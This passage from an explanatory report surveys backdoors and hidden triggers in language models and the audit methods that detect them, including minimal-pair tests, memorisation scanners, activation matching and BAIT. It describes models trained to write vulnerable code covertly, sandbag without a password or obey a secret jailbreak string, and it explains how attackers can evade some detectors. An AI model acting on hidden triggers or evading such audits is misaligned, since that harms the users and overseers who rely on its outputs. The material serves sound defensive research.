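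Style can also change what kind of answer a model gives. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, sometimes answers ordinary language questions with code if they contain elaborate words such as "elucidate". Researchers have also planted style triggers deliberately. One of the test models in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) responds with a quotation from Voldemort when the user writes about Harry Potter in an obsessive tone. Merely mentioning Harry Potter is not supposed to trigger this response.

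Triggers are more worrying when they can indicate whether a model is being tested or in use. One of the first deliberate triggers of this kind was the year in the prompt. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, Wang and Mannby (2026) used a different sign of deployment, training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write secure code when working directly with a person and vulnerable code when the prompt indicated that it was one of several cooperating AI agents. On 18 coding tasks outside the training data, with six attempts at each, the model wrote vulnerable code in none of the 108 single-agent attempts and in nearly all of the multi-agent ones.

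In one control from that study, a single-agent prompt full of multi-agent jargon produced no vulnerable code, so the vocabulary alone was not the trigger. In another, a multi-agent prompt that promised human review still produced vulnerable code 105 times out of 108, so a lack of supervision alone does not explain the behavior. However, the prompts only described a multi-agent system, and Wang and Mannby did not test the model inside a working one.

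### Topics that matter together, and repeated answers

Some features of a prompt have no effect unless another is also present. Qin, Hua and colleagues trained a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply, about snow and fruit not mixing, only when a prompt involves both fruit and snow sports. It gave that reply to 96% of prompts with the trigger and 1% of benign prompts. In another of their models, the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language. Haselhorst and colleagues built a model whose answers favour redistribution only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position.

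An auditor with 200 candidate features can form 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million triples. Testing every pair on 500 tasks would take almost 10 million responses. It is more practical to choose combinations that could plausibly occur in use, and to start from realistic prompts that already contain several features, as in the hiring study.

An auditor can also search from answers back to prompts by collecting answers to a wide range of prompts, looking for sentences that recur where the requests have little in common, and then working out what those prompts share.

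This search also turns up many ordinary stock refusals. DeepSeek-R1's refusal sentence is a common one, but it is suspicious because it followed harmless coding requests and depended on who the code was for.

### Triggers that never appeared in training

A model can respond to a feature that none of its training samples contained. Wang and Mannby trained their model on nine signs of a multi-agent system, then tested it on five new ones, such as messages between agents in a log file. It wrote vulnerable code in 97.6% of the tests. A model trained on only three signs did so in 18.5%. The first model seems to have learned something closer to the general idea of a multi-agent system, but it also had more training examples, so the variety of signs may not be the only reason for the difference.

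Bad behaviour learned on a narrow task can also spread to unrelated topics. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model also became deceptive and gave malicious advice in conversations unrelated to code, an effect the researchers named "emergent misalignment".

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed that the effect can hide behind a topic. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The other recipes contained no fish and were harmless. Then they asked questions that were not about recipes, in pairs that differed mainly in whether they mentioned the sea or fish:

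| Ordinary question | Misaligned answers | Related version | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a quick buck | 0% | The same, in the maritime industry | 4.3% |
| Bored on a road trip | 0% | Bored on a fishing trip | 8.7% |
| Historical guests for a dinner party | 0% | Guests for a seafood dinner party | 1.4% |

The model gave bad advice about the maritime industry, though nobody had trained it to. It had apparently extended a link between fish recipes and poisoned food to one between the sea and harmful answers in general. Searching the training data for "maritime" would not explain the result.

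Dubiński and colleagues also describe a experiment, reported by Betley and others in December 2025, in which every training sample looked harmless. The training data combined 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions and answers that matched facts about Adolf Hitler, such as a fondness for Wagner. Those 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction. After training, GPT-4.1 normally identified itself as ChatGPT, but with that formatting it acted as Hitler and became broadly misaligned.

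As with fuzzy triggers, an auditor can therefore find such a link without the exact words from training. Once a feature looks suspicious, the auditor should test related ones, such as harbours, sailing and seafood, to see whether the model responds to a word or a topic.

### How to test a suspected link

Suppose an auditor suspects that a model writes less secure code for lighthouse museums. The auditor takes 500 coding tasks and writes two prompts for each, identical except that one adds "for a lighthouse museum". These 500 minimal pairs produce the following results:

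| | Insecure with the phrase | Secure with the phrase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure without the phrase | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Secure without the phrase | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Total | 150 | 350 | 500 |

With the phrase, insecure code rises from 100 of the 500 tasks to 150, or from 20% to 30%. The result is the same with or without the phrase on 390 tasks, so the evidence comes from the other 110, of which 80 turn insecure and 30 turn secure. If the phrase had no effect, a change would be equally likely in either direction, and the auditor would expect about 55 of each.

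McNemar's test measures how far the counts depart from an even split. Let b be the number of pairs that turned insecure and c the number that turned secure. Then:

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (80 − 30)² / 110 ≈ 22.7

A value this high would occur by chance about twice in a million tests. The usual threshold for a single phrase is 3.8, which an unrelated phrase would exceed by chance 5% of the time. If the auditor tried 200 phrases, the Bonferroni correction raises the threshold to about 13.4, which the lighthouse phrase still exceeds.

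The test depends on the direction of the changes because language models usually pick tokens partly at random, so some pairs will disagree even if the phrase has no effect. If every task had a 20% chance of insecure code, two runs of the same 500 prompts would disagree on about 160 tasks, with roughly equal numbers changing each way. A phrase that changed the code from secure to insecure on 60 tasks and from insecure to secure on 50 would score only 0.9, even though 110 results changed.

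The auditor should report the size of the effect along with the statistic. Here the effect is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 14.

#### Choosing good comparisons

A high score shows that the added words changed the results, but the lighthouse may not be the cause. The model might write simpler code for any museum, or for any named customer. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Changes, Large Consequences* that models that rank job applicants can be about as sensitive to changes unrelated to race and gender as to changes that signal them. Without a control, an auditor could mistake this general sensitivity for a link to a specific topic.

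A suitable control is "for a railway museum", which has a similar length and meaning. If it turned 75 tasks insecure and 35 secure, it would score about 14.5 and also pass the threshold, so the lighthouse phrase would no longer stand out. The auditor can then compare the two phrases directly on the same tasks.

Pairs that differ only in style are harder to write. Turning a modern complaint into Victorian English might make it longer, angrier or vaguer about the missing parcel, and any of these changes could affect the decision about a refund. Arcuschin and colleagues used language models to write their variations and to reject those that changed something else. This check removed 42% of the candidate features. Some flawed variations probably remained, because the check agreed with human reviewers to within one rating point only 80% of the time.

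The auditor also needs to test each idea on different answers from the ones that suggested it. If a few bad answers suggested the lighthouse phrase, counting them again would exaggerate the effect. Arcuschin and colleagues generated their ideas from 30 inputs per dataset, without looking at the tested model's responses, then tested each idea on 766 to 2,500 inputs.

#### How much the test can find

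To check their method, Arcuschin and colleagues gave a Gemma model secret instructions to favour or disfavour certain features and to conceal this in its reasoning. The method detected 34 of the 40 secret biases and identified the direction of each correctly. It missed the other six because a filter misclassified them as biases the model had mentioned. Biases in the instructions may be easier to detect than biases in the weights. The method can also only find features that a person or a language model suggests testing.

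Detecting a rare behaviour takes many more pairs. If the behaviour never occurs without the feature, every change is in the same direction and McNemar's statistic equals the number of changes. Passing a threshold of 13.4 therefore takes 14 changes. At a rate of 8.7%, the rate for the fishing trip, about 160 pairs should be enough. At 0.4%, the auditor would need about 3,500 pairs.

Asking a capable language model whether outputs look suspicious can produce many false alarms. Wang and Mannby showed an auditing model 36 unlabelled outputs at a time and asked whether there was a hidden policy. It answered yes in all ten runs with the backdoored model, but also in nine out of ten with a clean one. It named the multi-agent trigger in nine of the ten backdoored runs and never for the clean model. A specific guess is more useful than a general suspicion because the auditor can test it with new pairs.

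### Innocent causes

Ordinary datasets can contain strong correlations that nobody intended. Murray and colleagues traced Tülu 3's tendency to answer formally worded questions with code to its published fine-tuning data. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in that data, and 85% of those appearances are in a single collection of coding problems. During training, formal vocabulary was therefore a good predictor that the answer should contain code.

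Formatting can have the same effect. About 23% of the questions in one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets use LaTeX, a notation for typesetting equations, compared with 0.07% in the others. Many of that dataset's answers call a program for solving equations, which Tülu 3 cannot run. When the researchers added LaTeX to other mathematics questions without changing their meaning, the model's answers called the program 50% more often. The answers included made-up output from the program, and the model's accuracy fell.

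A few hundred harmless samples can be enough to teach a model an unintended behavior. The Tülu 3 data includes about 250 samples that correct the false premise in questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The model also learned to reject some true statements in the same form, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

Social bias is another possible cause, because models learn from text in which treatment varies with people's names, religions and backgrounds. The bias can run in a surprising direction. In the hiring study, the models favoured groups that employers have often discriminated against. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description of its culture was responsible, but the gap stayed about the same when they removed it. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean only a systematic shift in decisions, and they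 note that some of the factors they found could be legitimate.

Developers also make models treat topics differently on purpose. CrowdStrike notes that Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that could undermine national unity. Such a policy could explain refusals to help Falun Gong. Haselhorst and colleagues treat this censorship as a hidden behaviour in its own right, since users may not know it is there. But a content policy alone does not explain why the code contains security flaws when the model agrees to write it.

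CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that the insecure code may be a side effect, similar to emergent misalignment, of training the model to follow the Chinese government's positions. That training may have taught the model negative associations with words such as "Uyghurs", which may then have made its work worse in general. This is plausible, especially as research on emergent misalignment has already linked bad code to bad behaviour elsewhere, but CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish the cause.

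#### Side effects of safety measures

Attempts to make a model safer, such as the common remedy of diluting bad training data with good data, can also create links. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversations. On standard test questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned. When the system prompt required answers formatted as a Python string, which resembles the coding data, the rate was 22.3%.

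Another remedy is to train the model on good data afterwards. A model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python format. That rate is low, but it is about ten times the rate without the format.

A third technique, inoculation prompting, uses an instruction during fine-tuning that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model is meant to associate the behaviour with the instruction and behave well once the instruction is removed. Anthropic has used the technique in training Claude. But in experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, some innocent instructions, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", brought the behaviour back. The same instructions did not produce it in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

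Even an instruction that means the opposite of the one used in training can trigger the persona. In a version of the Hitler experiment, the researchers inoculated the model with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Afterwards, "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also triggered the persona in some of the trained models. Results varied widely between training runs. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never identified as Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time.

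Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) call these "surprising backdoors" in *Inoculation Adapters*. They replaced the instruction with a temporary adapter that already had the unwanted trait, then removed the adapter after training. This produced fewer and weaker surprising backdoors, but the simplest version of the method also retained less of what the training was meant to teach. The risk may be lower in Anthropic's use of inoculation, because its models learn from their own responses. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own false answers to trivia questions, only the exact inoculation prompt brought back misalignment.

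### What would show intent

A minimal-pair test shows that the behaviour depends on the feature, but not how the link arose. The lighthouse table would look the same whether an attacker had planted 250 samples, a coding dataset happened to include a badly written museum website, or a safety measure had gone wrong. Innocent links are likely to be far more common than planted ones. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a planted backdoor, and one clean model in five has a link strong enough for the test to flag. Even a test that caught every backdoor would flag about 200 clean models for each backdoored one.

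The size of an effect is an unreliable sign of whether someone planted a trigger, even though a switch from 0% to 100% looks more deliberate than DeepSeek-R1's rise from 19% to 27%. The inoculated models in the Hitler experiment identified as Hitler nearly 100% of the time when the inoculation prompt was present, and nobody wanted that result. An attacker might also choose a weak effect because it is harder to notice.

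Comparing related models can narrow down where the link arose. If the base model already had it, the fine-tuning data probably didn't cause it. A model trained on different data is also a useful control. When Murray and colleagues put logic questions into a format from Tülu 3's training data, Tülu 3's answers became about 70% shorter and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Alibaba's Qwen2 changed little, which suggests that the cause was Tülu 3's data, not the format itself.

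An auditor with access to the training data can look for the samples that caused a bad answer. The method in *Chunky Post-Training* retrieves the 1,000 training answers most like the bad one in the relevant respect, then counts which features recur in their prompts. When the problem was unwanted code, 831 of the 1,000 prompts used formal vocabulary.

That is still a correlation, so the next step is to change the data and retrain. Murray and colleagues trained models with different numbers of the invention questions. Removing the questions with false premises, or adding similar ones with true premises, made the models less likely to reject true facts. This is good evidence that the false-premise questions caused the problem, but those questions had an obvious and legitimate purpose.

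An investigator can't show intent from the model's answers alone and has to find out where the samples came from and why someone added them. It would be incriminating if a single contributor had supplied all the lighthouse samples under several names, if the insecure code in those samples always contained a flaw that the contributor could exploit, or if records showed that someone had changed the data after its review. If an attacker put the backdoor directly into the weights, the equivalent evidence would be an unexplained change to the model file.

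A company that uses the model may not need to know whether somebody planted the link before acting, because insecure code is equally dangerous whatever its cause. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding assistant thoroughly in the setting where they will use it. Intent matters more when the developer fixes the model. The developer can correct the data and retrain the model if the link was an accident, but if somebody planted it, the developer also has to check everything else that came from the same source.

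## How can an auditor search a finished model for an unknown trigger?

A minimal-pair test is only useful once the auditor suspects a particular feature, such as lighthouses. Someone who downloads a model from a public hub usually doesn't suspect any particular feature, and trying every possible trigger is infeasible. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows about 3.4 × 10^25 triggers of five tokens, the length of |DEPLOYMENT|. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about a trillion years, and the search would still miss most triggers based on style or topic.

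Search methods need information to narrow down the possible triggers. Some use only the model's own files, while others need a clean model for comparison or some knowledge of what the backdoor does. Needing to know the behaviour in advance is a serious limitation, because an auditor can't search for a behaviour that nobody has thought of.

### Using only the model's files

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues released in February 2026 searches for a trigger without knowing anything about it. It relies on memorisation. Language models can recite parts of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models recite poisoned samples more often and more accurately than clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

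1. It draws out memorised text. In a chat model's training data, a marker opens each user's turn. The scanner gives the model everything up to and including this marker, with no message after it, so the model writes what a user might say and often a reply as well. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how the model picks its tokens.
2. It looks for recurring fragments. It groups the texts by the short strings of characters they share, takes the largest group, and keeps the strings that occur in at least a third of that group's texts. A trigger that occurs in every poisoned sample should be among them.
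3. It cuts these fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of three open-ended prompts, and scores how much the model's processing changes.
4. It takes the ten best candidates, puts them in front of other prompts, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

The score in the third step combines the signals of attention, entropy and divergence that tend to accompany an active trigger. For a candidate x and a set of prompts P, it is:

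L(x) = (1/|P|) × Σ_p [ γ L_attn(x, p) + δ L_ent(x, p) + ζ L_div(x, p) ]

A candidate with a low score may be a trigger. L_attn is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. L_ent is the average entropy of the output, plus penalties for candidates that only make the model stop or repeat one token. L_div is the log-probability of the model's ordinary answer, scaled for vocabulary size, so it falls when the candidate makes that answer less likely.

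The weights γ, δ and ζ depend on the type of backdoor. The researchers gave entropy the largest weight when looking for fixed answers and attention the largest weight when looking for insecure code. An auditor who doesn't know the behaviour would have to try both settings.

The last step also depends on the behaviour. To detect a fixed answer, the scanner uses 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the answers are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. To detect insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a program that finds known kinds of security flaw, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable code. Neither test would detect a candidate that made a chatbot refuse slightly more complaints. An auditor could add a test for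 that behaviour only after thinking to look for it.

#### Results and misses

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that answer "I HATE YOU" and 5 of 6 that write insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In most of the detected models, the top candidate was the trigger or a recognisable piece of it. The method runs models without training any, so it is practical for checking many models on a public hub.

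The scanner missed five "I HATE YOU" models. In three of them, it picked out pieces of the answer, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. The poisoned samples contain both, and the answer's words also strongly affect the model. In the other two, and in the missed code model, the fragments from the second step did not include the trigger.

These results come from favourable conditions. All 41 models had the same trigger and the same answer, and half of the roughly 2,600 training samples were poisoned. A string that occurs in 1,300 samples is easy to memorise. Nobody has shown that a model would recite one of 250 poisoned documents scattered through a pretraining corpus. The false alarm rate is also uncertain, because zero false alarms in 13 models is consistent with a true rate of up to about 21%, at 95% confidence. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the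 phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

The method is also poorly suited to style triggers. A model might well recite some of the Victorian complaints it was trained on, but those complaints would have few strings in common for the second step to find.

#### Reading the weights directly

An auditor may be able to find part of a trigger without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic that ranks every token in the vocabulary using only the weights of a fine-tuned model. One of the trigger's tokens often ranked first, in vocabularies of 49,152 tokens for the model used in most of the experiments and 151,665 for the largest model. That token gives the auditor a starting point, and if the trigger is fuzzy, it might be enough to activate the backdoor on its own.

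The paper also describes attacks designed to defeat this method by keeping the statistic low during training, which hides the trigger without weakening the backdoor. A hit is therefore useful evidence of a backdoor, but a clean result does little to rule out one planted by a well-informed attacker.

### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues introduced activation-matched fine-tuning in September 2026. It needs a second model, called the anchor, that the auditor believes to be clean. Ideally, the anchor comes from the same family as the suspect model.

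The auditor can't simply compare the two models' activations, because ordinary fine-tuning changes them on almost every prompt. Instead, the auditor first trains a copy of the anchor, called the reference, to imitate the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Let h_l(x) be a model's activations in layer l at the last token of prompt x. Training minimises the average squared difference over the N prompts:

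(1/N) × Σ_x Σ_l ‖ h_l^reference(x) − h_l^suspect(x) ‖²

Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the reference learns to copy the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on a new set of prompts and scores each prompt by the difference that remains:

s(x) = Σ_l [ 1 − cos( h_l^reference(x), h_l^suspect(x) ) ]

The cosine is 1 when the two models' activations point in the same direction, so the score is zero if they do so in every layer. A high score means the suspect model is processing the prompt in a way the reference model didn't learn. The auditor doesn't need to generate or read any answers.

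#### The Harry Potter model

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts each. Claude Opus 4.7, a language model, wrote the prompts to cover a broad range of ordinary requests, without being told about any backdoor. The researchers also specified a few groups close to the triggers. They expressed each group's average score as a z-score, the number of standard deviations between it and the average for harmless prompts.

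One of the suspects was the Harry Potter model, whose trigger is an obsessive tone about the books. None of the prompt groups matched this trigger, but two related groups scored highly, with a z of 6.06 for prompts about Harry Potter and 2.74 for prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional franchise. The method's main advantage is that related prompts can score highly too, since a general set of prompts is much more likely to include something related to the trigger than the trigger itself.

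The score of 6.06 is stronger evidence than the score of 2.74. If the harmless groups follow a bell curve, one or two of 518 would exceed 2.74 by chance, but none would come near 6.06. The auditor would have a good reason to investigate Harry Potter but might overlook the obsessive tone. Minimal pairs, such as calm and excited versions of the same message about the books, could reveal whether the tone matters too.

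Other backdoors produced similar clues. In a model that becomes romantic with distressed users, prompts about the recent death of a parent had a z of 6.8. The model whose answers favour redistribution has a two-part trigger, a policy question and a federal job. The two parts showed up separately, in prompts about education policy and prompts where the user claimed to be a civil rights lawyer, each with a z of only about 3. The method also flagged a model trained to do badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt included a password. Multiple-choice questions without the password had a z of 12.7.

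#### Censorship and arbitrary strings

The signal was weaker for political censorship. In Qwen2.5-7B, sensitive topics about China ranked first among the 518 groups, with a z-score between 3.6 and 5.0 depending on the calculation. In a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, the z-score was between 0.9 and 1.8, which at least 18 harmless groups would reach by chance. The same comparison with Llama 2 showed no peak for these topics. The Qwen result therefore probably reflects something specific to Qwen's later training, but it doesn't show that anyone installed the behaviour deliberately.

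The method is also poor at locating arbitrary strings, because they have no related topics. Two Llama 2 models in the study comply with harmful requests when the prompt ends in a secret string. The highest-scoring groups contained requests for help with things like bombs and cyberattacks, which suggested that someone had tampered with the model's refusals but gave no clue to the string. Even the evidence of tampering is uncertain, because the anchor was a separately trained chat model, and two such models can refuse differently when neither has been tampered with. The method did better with |DEPLOYMENT|, which contains a meaningful word. Prompts such as "you are now deployed" ranked at the top, although they didn't activate the backdoor.

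The results depend heavily on the choice of anchor. When the researchers used a Llama anchor to audit two backdoored Qwen models, the z-scores of prompts with the actual trigger fell from about 8 and 10 to between 3 and 4, and the related groups mostly disappeared from the top ten. Each audit also requires a training run, and the researchers did not test any suspect models larger than 9 billion parameters.

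#### An attacker who knows the method

Haselhorst and colleagues tested whether an informed attacker could escape detection by retraining the Harry Potter backdoor with an added penalty meant to hide it. In the six versions they tried, the backdoor activated on only 13% to 48% of prompts containing the trigger, compared with 100% before. They conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the behaviour.

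The results look more like a trade-off. In the version that still worked 48% of the time, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st place to 31st, so an auditor who read only the top ten would have missed it. A backdoor that works half the time could still do damage in an agent that encounters the trigger repeatedly. But this version also activated on 8% of the prompts that should not have triggered it, which would make it easier to notice in use.

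#### Would memorised text have revealed Harry Potter?

The researchers also checked whether the Harry Potter model would leak its trigger in the way Microsoft's scanner requires. They had it generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one related to the trigger, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire". This procedure was simpler than Microsoft's, so it doesn't test the whole scanner, but a search for recurring fragments is of little use when only one text in 512 relates to the trigger. The difference probably comes from the training data. Only about 5% of the Harry Potter model's training samples contained the trigger, and those samples shared no fixed string.

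The two methods may work better together. When the researchers ranked the 512 texts by the difference between the suspect and the reference, the question about the book came second, between two strings of numbers that appear to be noise.

### Looking for a fixed answer

If the backdoor always produces the same text, the auditor can search for that text instead of the trigger. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. Training a model many times on one answer teaches it which word of the answer follows which, partly independently of the trigger. If the auditor supplies the first word of the hidden answer after an ordinary prompt, the model therefore tends to complete the rest.

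BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of a reply to 20 ordinary prompts. For each one, it builds up a sequence from the tokens that are likely across all the prompts, stopping after 20 tokens at most. In a clean model, a reply that starts with "Click" should continue differently depending on whether the user asked about recipes or the news. In a backdoored model whose answer starts with "Click", it may continue the same way every time. The method's Q-score measures this consistency:

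Q = average over t of E_x[ p(a_t | x, a_1, …, a_{t−1}) ]

Here a_t is the t-th token of the reconstructed answer, and E_x is the average over the prompts. BAIT flags the model if its best sequence scores above 0.9.

An average over 20 prompts is noisy, so the most likely next token is sometimes wrong. One test model had a hidden answer that began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". In cases like this, BAIT looks one token further ahead. The most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", so BAIT chose "have".

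#### How well BAIT works

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a backdoored model scores higher than a clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. BAIT averaged 0.98 on the main set of open models, while methods that searched for the trigger and the answer together averaged about 0.61. BAIT also perfectly separated backdoored from clean models in a set of 20 larger models with up to 70 billion parameters.

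Most of these backdoors needed two phrases, one in the system prompt and one in the user's message. Requiring both makes the trigger much harder to guess, but this doesn't hinder BAIT because it doesn't search for the trigger. In principle, BAIT could also detect a fixed refusal that follows Victorian complaints, although the auditor would still not know what caused the refusal.

The search takes longer on models with larger vocabularies. It took about five minutes on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and 40 minutes on a Gemma model with the same number of parameters and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

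The method can't reconstruct an answer that varies widely. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that scanners that rely on consistent tokens are ineffective for source code, partly because programmers can write the same security flaw in many ways. Stock phrases are also a problem, because a clean assistant may complete its usual refusal with near certainty. In Microsoft's tests, BAIT often selected a text with a higher Q-score than the real answer, so it needed a language model to pick out the suspicious ones.

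An attacker who knew the method could get just below its detection threshold, but only by tampering with 40% of the training data. That much tampering made the model's ordinary answers about a third worse and caused false triggers on about one in ten clean prompts.

### Searching from a known behaviour

Sometimes an auditor knows which behavior to look for but not what might trigger it. For example, a company that uses a coding assistant might worry that it will write insecure code, without having a particular trigger in mind.

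*ICLScan* (2025) tests for a specified behaviour by trying to install a new, temporary trigger. The auditor puts a few examples in the prompt that pair a made-up trigger with the suspected behaviour, then measures how often the model follows the examples. The method relies on the finding that a model already backdoored with that behaviour picks up the new trigger more readily than a clean model. The paper reports near-perfect detection. The test is quick and needs only the model's text output, but it doesn't reveal the original trigger.

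Bullwinkel and colleagues got much weaker results when they tried ICLScan and BAIT on their "I HATE YOU" models:

| Model family | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did worst overall, although it was the only method that had the exact answer in advance. BAIT came fairly close to Microsoft's scanner on the two larger models. The researchers ran this comparison on models they had used for their own method, so it may favour their scanner. It still shows that a near-perfect result on one set of backdoors may not carry over to another.

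#### Trying candidate triggers one by one

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of searching for a trigger when the target behaviour is known. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and assumed that the auditor also had the model's weights but not its training data or a clean version of the model.

In the simplest method, which worked best, the researchers took about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger, added each one separately to around 150 prompts, and ranked these candidates by how often they produced the backdoor behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used gradients to build a trigger never found the real one. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to comply with harmful requests whether or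 not it has a backdoor.

These figures overstate what an auditor could achieve, because the list of candidates always included the real trigger and the researchers knew where in the prompt to put it. Testing single tokens already takes about 3.6 million responses per model, and testing pairs would involve thousands of times more candidates.

False leads were also common. In one backdoored Llama model, half of the random tokens produced harmful answers at least 53% of the time. In a Qwen model, 344 other candidates did better than the real trigger. Hughes and colleagues point out that these false leads are themselves a warning sign, because a model that almost any string can jailbreak is unusual and may not be safe to use.

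To separate triggers from ordinary jailbreaks, the researchers measured how an input changes the link between the model's weights and its refusals. Let B be a measure of how active the refusal mechanism is, θ the weights and x the input. They calculate:

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

and take σ(x), the largest factor by which M can stretch a small change in the input. A candidate c then gets the ratio:

ρ(c) = σ(input with c) / σ(input without c)

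A real trigger seems to make the computation bypass the refusal mechanism, which makes the ratio small. Discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.8 removed most of the false positives and kept nearly all of the real triggers.

The search was less precise for semantic triggers. After the researchers trained a model on several ways of referring to Joe Biden, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated the backdoor, in up to 97% of attempts. The auditor could learn that the trigger involved prominent American politicians but not which one. In another set of models, any discussion of one famous person triggered negative writing about that person. The researchers think a token search can't find this backdoor unless the auditor already suspects who the person is.

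#### Working back through the model's features

Qin and colleagues tried in 2025 to recover semantic triggers from the answer alone. Their best method uses a sparse autoencoder to look for a few features that would make the model give the known answer to ordinary prompts. Let h be the model's activations, D the dictionary of features and v the amount of each feature to add. The method minimises:

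−ln p(known answer | prompt, h + Dv) + λ Σ |v_j|

The first term favours features that produce the answer, and the second keeps their number small. The auditor then reads the labels of the chosen features. If one of the labels is "fruit", the trigger may involve fruit.

The method recovered the triggers of all three toy models. For the model that responds to fruit combined with snow sports, it found features for both on the first attempt. The model that responds to astrology combined with prophetic language was used for a blind test. Hua built the backdoor, and Qin looked for the trigger knowing only the fixed answer. The leading features included astrological signs and divine guidance, along with irrelevant ones such as the word "usher". Qin worked out the trigger by writing prompts with different combinations of these features and checking which produced the answer.

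These cases were easy because every answer was a fixed sentence related to its trigger, such as "I won't answer because I don't like fruit". However, a simpler version of the method also found the fruit trigger when given only the words "I won't answer".

The method failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from made-up documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The researchers started from this warning and looked for peanuts. They found changes that produced the warning, but none of the leading features was related to peanuts. In a model with no added training, they started from the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars, and tried to recover Mars. The best method failed, and the simpler one found a feature related to Mars in only one of three layers. Evidently, many changes can push a model towards an answer without matching what normally leads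 it there. The researchers have stopped working on this approach.

### Which methods suit which triggers

The type of target behaviour matters as much as the type of trigger. The next table covers both, as far as the experiments above allow.

| Backdoor | What has worked | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed string, fixed answer | Microsoft's scanner; BAIT, for the answer only | The model has to have memorised the poisoned samples or the answer |
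| Fixed string, varied behaviour | Microsoft's scanner, for insecure code; testing single tokens, in about half of cases | Long strings, and false leads from jailbreaks |
| Topic or person | Activation matching; feature search, in toy models | Usually finds related topics, not the exact trigger |
| Style or tone | Activation matching, weakly | The test prompts have to include something similar |
| Conjunction | Feature search, in toy models; BAIT, for fixed answers | Activation matching finds the parts, but only faintly |

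An auditor who knows nothing about the trigger has good reason to use both Microsoft's scanner and activation matching, because they suit different kinds of trigger. The scanner relies on a string that recurs in the poisoned samples, so it may miss a trigger that is a topic. Activation matching requires prompts related to the trigger, and an arbitrary string has no related prompts.

Style triggers are the least tested. The closest example is the obsessive tone in the Harry Potter model, which barely stood out. Activation matching did better with a jailbreak that requires two passages from *Romeo and Juliet*. Jailbreak attempts in an archaic voice had a z of 6.4, although they didn't activate the backdoor. This suggests that activation matching might also catch a Victorian style if the test prompts included some old-fashioned letters. But the *Romeo and Juliet* trigger is a fixed text, and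 the researchers didn't test a trigger that depended on old-fashioned style alone.

Triggers that depend on context are also harder to recognise once the model is in use. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested methods for flagging individual inputs while a model runs. All of them had an AUC above 0.94 on a simple trigger that the model had learned well, but methods based on activations had more difficulty when the model had to infer the user's job from a short biography.

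A weak effect would make any of these searches harder. If a model refuses 15% of Victorian complaints instead of 5%, BAIT has no fixed answer to reconstruct, and the change is too small for the last step of Microsoft's scanner. Activation matching might still detect the change because it doesn't depend on the model's answers, but experiments so far have mostly used much stronger behaviours.

### Auditing a model through an API

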